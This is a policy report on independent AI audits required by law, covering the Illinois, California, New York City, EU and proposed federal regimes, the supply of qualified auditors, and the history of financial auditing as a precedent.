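# Independent audits of AI systems required by law: the supply of auditors and the limits of their methods

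## What an independent AI audit is and which laws call for one

An independent AI audit checks an AI system, or the company that developed it, against stated criteria. The auditor neither built the system nor belongs to the developer, and the company being examined is called the auditee. The process resembles financial auditing, in which an outside accountant compares a company's books with published accounting rules and signs an opinion that investors and regulators can use. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require similar checks for AI. New York City has enforced a rule on outside bias audits of hiring software since 2023. Illinois will require yearly audits of the companies that develop the most powerful models from 2028, and the European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment of some products before they can go on sale.

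People use the word "audit" for many different kinds of work. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the civil-liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that policymakers and practitioners often treat auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, and then expect different things from the same exercise.

In internal testing, a developer's own staff test its system. They can be very thorough because they have direct access to everything, but outsiders cannot tell how they chose the tests or which results they left out. An evaluation measures what a single model can do, or how it behaves, on a set of tasks. For example, it might measure how often the model answers chemistry questions correctly or agrees to write malicious code. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. An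 audit may draw on many such measurements, along with documents and interviews, to judge whether the auditee met the criteria.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and customers or regulators may rely on it without looking further. Some audits lead to a certificate, but an audit under the Illinois law produces a report on the developer's compliance and does not certify the model. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate.

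Auditors can be independent to different degrees. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine American auditing regimes, distinguishes auditors inside the developer, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders with no such tie, such as public agencies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. Most American laws and bills on frontier AI accept an outsider whom the developer pays, and try to limit the effect on the auditor's independence. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result, but it would let the developer choose the auditor. In these laws and bills, an "independent" auditor is therefore usually one that is separate from the developer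 but may be paid by it.

### Two kinds of system

A narrow system is an AI system that does one task, with a fixed kind of input and a fixed kind of output. For example, a hiring tool might take an applicant's CV, and perhaps a questionnaire, and return a score from 0 to 100. The employer then interviews everyone above some cut-off. An auditor knows beforehand that every output will be a score in this range, so they can compare the scores of men and women, or of older and younger applicants, across thousands of cases.

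A generative model produces open-ended text, images, code or actions, and people can put it to many uses. For example, users ask a general chatbot for cover letters, help with failing programs and advice about rashes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the related term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Nobody can list every input a generative model will receive, and its answers can't be placed on a scale.

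The two examples can overlap, since an employer can ask a chatbot to score CVs. An auditor could then compare scores across groups much as before, but the results would cover only that use of the chatbot.

Bogen's survey arranges assessments by how specific their question is, from an open search for harms that nobody has yet thought of to a check of one harm against one defined metric. The scoring tool suits the more specific assessments. A chatbot needs assessments across the whole range, and the open search has no natural stopping point.

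### What an audit examines, and in what steps

An audit can examine an AI system's behaviour, its developer's processes, or compliance with a law. An audit of behaviour looks at what the system does, such as whom a scoring tool favours or what a chatbot will tell a user who asks about nerve agents. An audit of processes examines how the company works, including who may approve a release, whether staff ran the safety tests that company policy requires, and how well the company guards its model against theft. An audit of compliance checks the company or the system against a statute, clause by clause. These types overlap because a statute may require a certain process or behaviour. Stein and colleagues divide audits slightly differently, into those of governance, security and the model.

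Which of these a law requires matters a great deal, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, would require every large developer to hire an auditor to check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. For companies above a much higher size threshold, an auditor would also assess whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. A company that fully followed a lax framework could receive a clean compliance report, and only the adequacy assessment would reveal the problem.

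California's legislature changed what an audit would examine while drafting SB 813. An earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system or model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted text, recorded in *SB 813* (2026) by the California news outlet CalMatters, defines it as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that compliance with state law requires. The definition shifted from the model to the company's arrangements around it, which is closer to what accountants already do.

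Whatever its object, an audit goes through three steps, which Stein and colleagues call developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging evidence.

For the scoring tool, the first step is to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap counts as a problem. The auditor then collects applications and scores, works out how often each group clears the cut-off, and judges whether the gaps exceed the limit. Each step takes skill but is straightforward to understand.

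For the chatbot, the first difficulty is setting the criteria. Suppose the model is required not to help anyone make a biological weapon. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, given that textbooks and search engines already offer some. Testers then have to try enough phrasings, in enough languages and with enough persistence, to represent a determined user. If the model refuses 995 times in 1,000, someone must still decide whether five failures are acceptable. Bogen recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run a test and disclose which version of the system they examined. That is sound advice, but it assumes someone knows where the limit should be. Under the House bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no test of the model can determine.

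The same body need not carry out every step of an AI audit. Stein and colleagues found that public agencies are heavily involved in all three steps in American aviation. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public agency judges only the auditors.

### Black-box and white-box access

What an auditor can find out also depends on how much access the developer gives them. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This is roughly what an ordinary customer can do, though the developer may allow the auditor many more queries or switch off some filters.

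White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. An auditor with the weights can look for signs of a behaviour that no test prompt has triggered, or modify the model to see how it responds without its trained refusals. Partial access to the internals is called grey-box access. For instance, an auditor might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, but not the weights.

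An auditor who can read a company's internal policies, test records and incident logs, and interview its staff, may still have no more access to the model than any subscriber. The House bill would entitle auditors to the materials, records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The list does not mention model weights, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they were necessary.

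### The laws

Six legal regimes often come up in debates about AI audits. They differ in whom they cover, and two do not require any AI company to undergo an audit. The EU act has two rows because its rules are not the same for all high-risk systems.

| Regime | Who is covered | What the audit examines | Compulsory? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city | Differences in the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes, within the year before use | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
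| EU AI Act: most uses in Annex III | Providers of systems for employment, education, law enforcement and other listed uses | Conformity with the act's requirements | Yes, but the provider assesses itself | First set for August 2026, postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: certain biometric systems, and products already subject to third-party checks | Providers of those systems and products | Conformity with the act's requirements | Yes, through a notified body (with an option of self-assessment for some biometric systems) | Biometrics as above; products first set for August 2027, postponed to August 2028 |
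| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers: more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act, including internal controls | Yes, every year | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) | Risks of an AI system or model | No | In force January 2027; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 |
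| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts audits of controls that state law makes necessary | The auditee's internal controls, processes or systems | Registration of auditors yes, audits no | January 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above set levels of computing power, revenue and AI spending | Compliance with the developer's own framework; for the largest, its adequacy too | It would be | One year after enactment at the earliest; the adequacy assessment waits for the first licensed IVO |

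Two New York laws are easily confused. The city's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit of hiring tools. The state's RAISE Act, like California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to publish and report but not to undergo an audit, as Cooley points out. Illinois adopted most of that template and added an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, singles out the annual audit as a significant step beyond what the other two states require.

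California's two laws regulate the suppliers of AI audits. SB 813 creates a procedure for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but expressly does not require developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 2029 without registering, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement. AB 1405 therefore binds auditors, and affects AI companies only when they use an auditor by choice or because another law requires it.

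The federal proposal, H.R. 9925, is still a bill. It has sponsors from both parties and was in committee in September 2026, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in the legislation database LegiScan.

### Who does the checking under the EU AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out several routes for assessing high-risk systems. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system without an outside auditor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces these routes in detail. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, a public authority that formally recognises assessors as competent and independent.

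The act calls this check a conformity assessment. The provider must use it to show that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before the system goes on the market. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Systems below the high-risk class need no conformity assessment. These include a general chatbot that its maker does not intend for any high-risk use, though the act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

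A system can be classed as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 1 of the list covers biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. Points 2 to 8 include critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks job applicants would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption, since its purpose is to influence who gets hired.

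For points 2 to 8, the provider must use the procedure that the act calls internal control. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the act and declares that the AI system conforms. No notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity) takes part. Although the EU act is far broader and longer than New York's law, it leaves the assessment of the scoring tool to the company that sells it, whereas a New York employer may not use the tool without an outside bias audit.

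The rule for biometric systems is more complicated and depends on technical standards. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards (those that European standards bodies write to support EU law) or the common specifications that the Commission issues as a substitute, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If no such standards are available, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. The number of biometric systems that go to an outside assessor therefore depends partly on how quickly committees finish the standards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

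The other way into the high-risk class is through product law. It applies when the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that law already requires a third-party assessment of the product. Certain medical devices and toys are examples. The provider then follows the procedure in the existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it, so the same assessor covers both and the act creates no new inspection. Vehicles sit in a separate part of Annex I, and Jacobs and colleagues find that no conformity assessment against the AI Act's requirements currently applies to them.

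Even the notified body is usually a private firm under contract to the provider, so it is less detached than the word "independent" may suggest. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the act for this. As a safeguard, a national accreditation body assesses and monitors notified bodies.

### Two limits and three positions

One limit on what any of these laws can deliver is the supply of auditors. A duty to hire a qualified independent auditor achieves little if few exist, or if those few already depend on the developers for income. The House bill seems to allow for a shortage, since its duty to retain an IVO would start only after the government had licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement".

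Audit methods are also limited. An auditor can learn a good deal about a narrow system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, but the same technique covers only a small part of what a generative model may do. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as "notoriously difficult" to construct, and adds that assessors struggle to foresee how people will use or misuse a system and agree little on which risks matter most. Solving these problems would require both better methods and people trained to apply them.

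Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three approaches to requiring audits. One is to require them now and let the profession grow to meet demand, roughly as Illinois has done. Another is to develop auditors, standards and methods before imposing the duty. California's two laws fit this approach, as does the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules. The third is that developers should not hire the auditor, at least for the most dangerous questions. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, and that private firms handle governance audits, security audits and black-box testing under public oversight. The FRONTIER Act would adopt the third approach only in part, since the IVO would need a federal licence but the developer would still choose and pay it.

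## The case for requiring audits first and letting the profession grow

Supporters of an immediate mandate argue that demand has to come first, because few firms will hire AI auditors or pay to develop methods until developers have to buy audits. Developers have little reason to buy an audit that might embarrass them, so a legislature that waits for a mature profession could wait indefinitely. In the meantime, only a developer's own staff would check whether it had kept its safety promises. Scott Wisor complained in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that "the AI companies grade their own homework." Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the Illinois law.

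Illinois politicians also argued against waiting. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported Governor JB Pritzker's view that the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability at ordinary people's expense. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill's wording, takes accounting firms as its model in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* because they "put their reputation on the line" whenever they approve a company's accounts.

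Supporters of requiring audits first disagree about how many auditors already exist. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, kept the audit clause because lawmakers had looked into it and found "a developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms able to do the work. James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, praise the law in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times) but write that it "describes a profession that does not exist". Illinois only needs existing firms to take on a few new clients if Didech is right, but if the Malackowskis are, the mandate has to create new auditors, which is a much bolder claim.

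### The Illinois law

Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

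Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue in the previous calendar year.

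From 2028, each large frontier developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

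An early version of the bill set almost no limits on who could be an auditor. At a committee hearing on May 13, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that amendments the following week clarified who could do the job. The final text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Like the House bill, the act bars both financial interests between auditor and developer and fees that depend on the findings.

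The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Those two offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact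 what they see as well. The act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Under Section 25 of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is unlikely to deter it on its own. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The section contains no penalty for a careless auditor.

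### What the audit leaves out

The Illinois act lists the topics a company's framework must cover but does not specify what the company must commit to on each one. Suppose a company commits to testing whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and to having a named executive review the results before release. The auditor can check that the tests took place before the release date and that the executive signed the form. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether those tests could have detected a dangerous model, or whether the executive made the right decision.

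Supporters of the law admit this. Wisor told Dougherty that a developer could pass such an audit with a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the required audit "relatively modest" and sees that as an advantage, because experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Checking a company's records against its written commitments is much easier than measuring safety.

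Checking a company against its own commitments is easier only if those commitments are definite. The NYU center found that several companies' frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can test that, because a company that never asks an expert has still kept its word. The act may encourage this kind of drafting. A company that breaks its framework can be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to write weaker or vaguer commitments.

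The audit also covers only part of the act. The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the framework and the developer's publication duties. The duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly than the text does, as covering the act's obligations in general. The act lets developers comply through a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. Oddly, Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting.

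One clause, however, could widen the auditor's job. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. On a literal reading, an audit of compliance with Section 10 covers this ban. An auditor might then have to judge whether a developer had good grounds for telling the public that a model was safe, which is hard to do without examining the evidence about the model itself. The act does not specify how far the auditor should go, and the first few audits will probably settle that in practice.

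### The history of financial auditing

The Malackowskis argue from history that professions like AI auditing form in response to a need for checks, and they give three American examples. An insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had set standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. After the 1929 crash, Congress passed the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which the Malackowskis say "built a profession" around companies instead of testing the companies directly. The Malackowskis' firm, AIQA Global, would benefit if Illinois followed this pattern, though that does not make the history wrong.

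The two Chicago examples fit the argument poorly because neither began with a law requiring companies to hire an auditor. Insurers and grain traders wanted reliable measurements for their own business and worked out how to make them. The Malackowskis' summary of the pattern also puts measurement first and the profession after it. This is closer to the view that methods should come before a mandate.

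The Securities Acts are a better comparison, because they did impose audits. The 1933 act required a company that offered securities to the public to file a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss statement, certified by an independent public or certified accountant. The 1934 act created the Securities and Exchange Commission and allowed it to require similar certification for the annual reports of companies listed on national exchanges. Together the acts made audits, already a common business practice, a legal duty for much of corporate America.

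But accounting was already an established profession when Congress required audits in 1933. New York began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, and by the mid-1920s every state had a similar law. Price Waterhouse had audited U.S. Steel, then the largest company in the country, since 1902. In 1917 the Federal Reserve Board published a guide to auditing balance sheets, which the accountants' national institute had prepared. Early in 1933, before Congress acted, the New York Stock Exchange announced that companies applying for a listing would need an independent audit. At the Senate hearings on the 1933 bill, Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of certified public accountants, argued that his members should do the audits. Frontier AI auditing in 2026 has no licence, no examination and no body that can expel a bad practitioner, so it is closer to accounting before 1896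 than to accounting in 1933.

Standards came more slowly than the acts. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company with audited accounts, had recorded about $19 million of inventory and receivables that did not exist. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses or written to the supposed customers, and the profession's customs did not require them to. The accountants' institute made both steps normal practice in 1939, and its members approved a general set of auditing standards in 1948, fifteen years after the first act. Those were the original "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that Illinois borrowed. No such set exists yet for audits of frontier developers, and the Illinois act does not direct any agency to write one.

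The 1933 act also made accountants liable to investors for false statements in the accounts they certified, unless they could show that they had investigated with reasonable care. This gave firms a strong financial reason to do the work properly even while formal standards were undeveloped. Illinois has created no comparable liability. The Transparency Coalition relies on reputation instead, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Andersen's collapse surely frightened other firms, but it happened almost seventy years after audits became compulsory. Congress evidently concluded that reputation was not enough, and responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

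The history of accounting supports part of the case for mandates. A legal duty can enlarge a profession and push it towards common standards, which might have taken even longer to develop without one. This history is much weaker evidence that a duty can create a profession almost from nothing, or that the early audits will be good.

### Weak audits and low demand

Trade groups raised the main objection while the bill was before the legislature. Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told The Center Square that no American company is "actually accredited or credentialed" to audit frontier models. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another industry group, warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google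 and Amazon, complained to WIRED of "untested auditors". All three represent companies with an interest in lighter regulation, but someone who wants strict audits could share their concern.

The worry is that the law will produce signed reports whether or not the audits are good. Each large developer must obtain an audit every year. One firm might read the company's policies and interview a few managers, while another might pull release records at random and compare them with what the framework promised. Until someone defines what a competent audit includes, both firms can call their work an audit and report that the developer substantially complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Readers of the published version may not be able to tell which kind of audit was done, though the act's requirement to describe the method will help. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software,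 which also began without licensed auditors, are the closest existing test of how such a requirement works in practice.

A weak start could also become permanent. Jonathan Iwry, who works on AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Schweikert that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm" instead of leading to stronger ones. Accountants gave up their early customs only after a scandal over $19 million of missing stock, and a comparable failure at a frontier developer might do far more harm.

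Supporters reply that the timetable allows for this. Lawmakers moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before the law requires one, which would give auditors practice while the stakes are low. The NYU center wants the state's emergency management agency to use the time to issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit includes.

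They also point out that the audit requirement covers few companies. Press reports on the bill name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The true number will soon be public, since large frontier developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027 and the agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Kudon has called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none. But a startup would not need an audit until its revenue passed $500 million, even if adapting a very large open model made it a frontier developer. His other point, that more companies will pass that mark as the industry grows, is fair, though the increase would be gradual.

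This reply is fairly convincing for 2028. Large accounting firms that hire some technical specialists could handle a small number of compliance audits, which mostly involve comparing records with written promises. Wisor expects developers to turn to these firms, or possibly to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organizations such as METR and Transluce. The Malackowskis doubt that research organizations could qualify, because many have research relationships with the developers. But the act bars a financial interest without defining the term, and a joint research project is not obviously one.

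However, low demand weakens the larger claim that requiring audits would make the profession grow. If only a few companies need one audit a year, existing firms can cope, but new firms have little reason to train staff or invest in methods. The 1934 act covered every company listed on a national exchange, whereas Illinois has created perhaps a handful of engagements, and one or two accounting firms could end up with all of them. The mandate would then work about as Didech expects, but it would not create the profession that the Malackowskis have in mind.

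More demand would have to come from other laws, which Illinois may have some influence over. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a federal standard can replace the state's rules only if it requires audits at least as rigorous. A developer therefore can't avoid the audit by signing up to a weaker federal scheme. Congress could still override the state law, and Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state regulation of AI developers. A firm deciding in 2027 whether to build an AI audit practice has to consider the chance that its only compulsory market will disappear.

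## The case for building auditors and methods before requiring audits

Some supporters of AI audits think governments should not require them until standards, training and accreditation are in place. They doubt that enough people can yet do the work competently.

The harm from requiring audits too early depends on the law. If a company can't sell a product until an auditor approves it, a shortage of auditors creates a queue. If the company only has to obtain a signed report each year, as in Illinois, superficial audits are more likely, because the company can hire whoever will sign soonest. Legislators who expect either problem may postpone the requirement, which penalises companies that spent money preparing for the original date.

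### Estimating the supply of audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*, although they want far more auditing than happens now. They propose that outside auditors use confidential information to examine frontier developers' safety and security. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. The group does not oppose mandates, but wants regulators to consult "realistic estimates of future auditing supply at a given quality" before imposing them. They argue that rising demand can enlarge the market, but that asking for more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

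The number of auditors needed depends heavily on how thorough the audits must be. Suppose eight developers each need a yearly audit that takes ten specialists three months. Two teams, or 20 people, could do them all. If the law instead required a team to monitor each developer all year, the work would take 80 people. A legislature that knew of only 30 qualified specialists could require the three-month audits but not the year-round monitoring.

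Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the field, published at least quarterly. The reports would track total audit capacity, whether audits contain enough detail for others to repeat them, and how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement between auditors seems the best test of readiness. If two firms read the same release records and only one finds a serious breach, the result depends on which firm the developer hired. Figures on capacity would also help settle the dispute between Didech and the Malackowskis over how many auditors exist.

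Auditors would probably disagree with each other at present, since the field has no generally accepted criteria for frontier audits that are detailed enough to apply. But waiting for finished standards is also a problem, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They suggest keeping the goals of an audit stable and letting the methods change. That is sensible, but it makes "ready" hard to define, because the methods will never be complete.

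### Accreditation and oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose that the organisations already evaluating AI set up an accreditation programme. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation through its certified staff and its quality management. People without a certificate could still do technical analysis, so newcomers would learn on the job. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a promising source of recruits because many already have the technical skills.

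They also want legislators to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal. The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and inspect auditors' work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To limit the industry's influence, a significant share of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing.

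The PCAOB is a slightly awkward model for putting oversight before a mandate, because Congress made audits compulsory decades before creating the board. An overseer's main threat is to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which matters only if clients insist on accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to apply some pressure before a mandate, but they expect that pressure to reach its limits.

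Lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors too. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor, so small firms might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, provided that someone remains liable for any harm. But accountants became more careful partly because investors could sue them. Lawmakers could protect auditors from lawsuits by the companies they audit, but not from lawsuits by people harmed by a careless audit.

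### California's two laws

California has begun to build parts of this system without requiring any developer to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. According to the enacted text in the legislation database GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how it will designate IVOs. Applicants must show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misrepresenting its work or lapses in cybersecurity.

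SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, but not to write audit methods itself. The working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers are the IVOs' likely customers. Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders on their overseer's board to dilute this kind of influence.

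Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods and disclose changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. An earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters summarised, also required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate. Legislators would have learned much more from that about whether a mandate was feasible.

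Legislators also removed the main incentive to hire an IVO. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated the private assessors. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption and, later, a plan for a new state commission to run the scheme. Under the final text, an audit is relevant to such a lawsuit but not conclusive.

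The presumption was risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But without the presumption, a developer gains little from an IVO beyond reputation and some help in court.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register, pay an annual fee and provide information about their certifications, standards and procedures. The act sets no examination or minimum experience, so registration is not a licence. An auditor must ensure that its team members have the necessary skills between them, and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The standards clause may require little at first in audits of frontier models.

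The act sets stricter requirements for audit reports. Under the text recorded by CalMatters, the auditor must give the evidence for its results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope. It must also list anything within that scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its access. These disclosures are valuable because a clean result means little if the auditor never saw the incident logs. But the report goes to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

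The independence rules bar an auditor from reviewing a system or control that it helped design or operate. They also bar financial or business ties that could impair its judgement, other than reasonable payment for the audit. People who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months cannot work on the audit, and those working on it may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban on accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text allows an auditor to join the company the day after the audit ends, which gives auditors who hope to work there a reason to be lenient.

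Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules largely by following their profession's standards. This makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, but general accounting standards do not cover how to test a model.

If someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Neither California law provides for the routine inspections that are central to the PCAOB's work.

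California's timetable is slower than Illinois's. SB 813 sets a 2028 deadline for the criteria and procedures but no date for the first designation. Compulsory audits in Illinois begin on the day of that deadline, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated anyone. The register may not open until a year later.

### Virginia's feasibility study

Virginia retreated further from its original plan. SB 384 would originally have created a state licence for IVOs, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill summary, *SB384* (2026). The legislature replaced the licence with a feasibility study by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that was also the source of California's SB 813, welcomed the Virginia law as the first to advance the IVO idea and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

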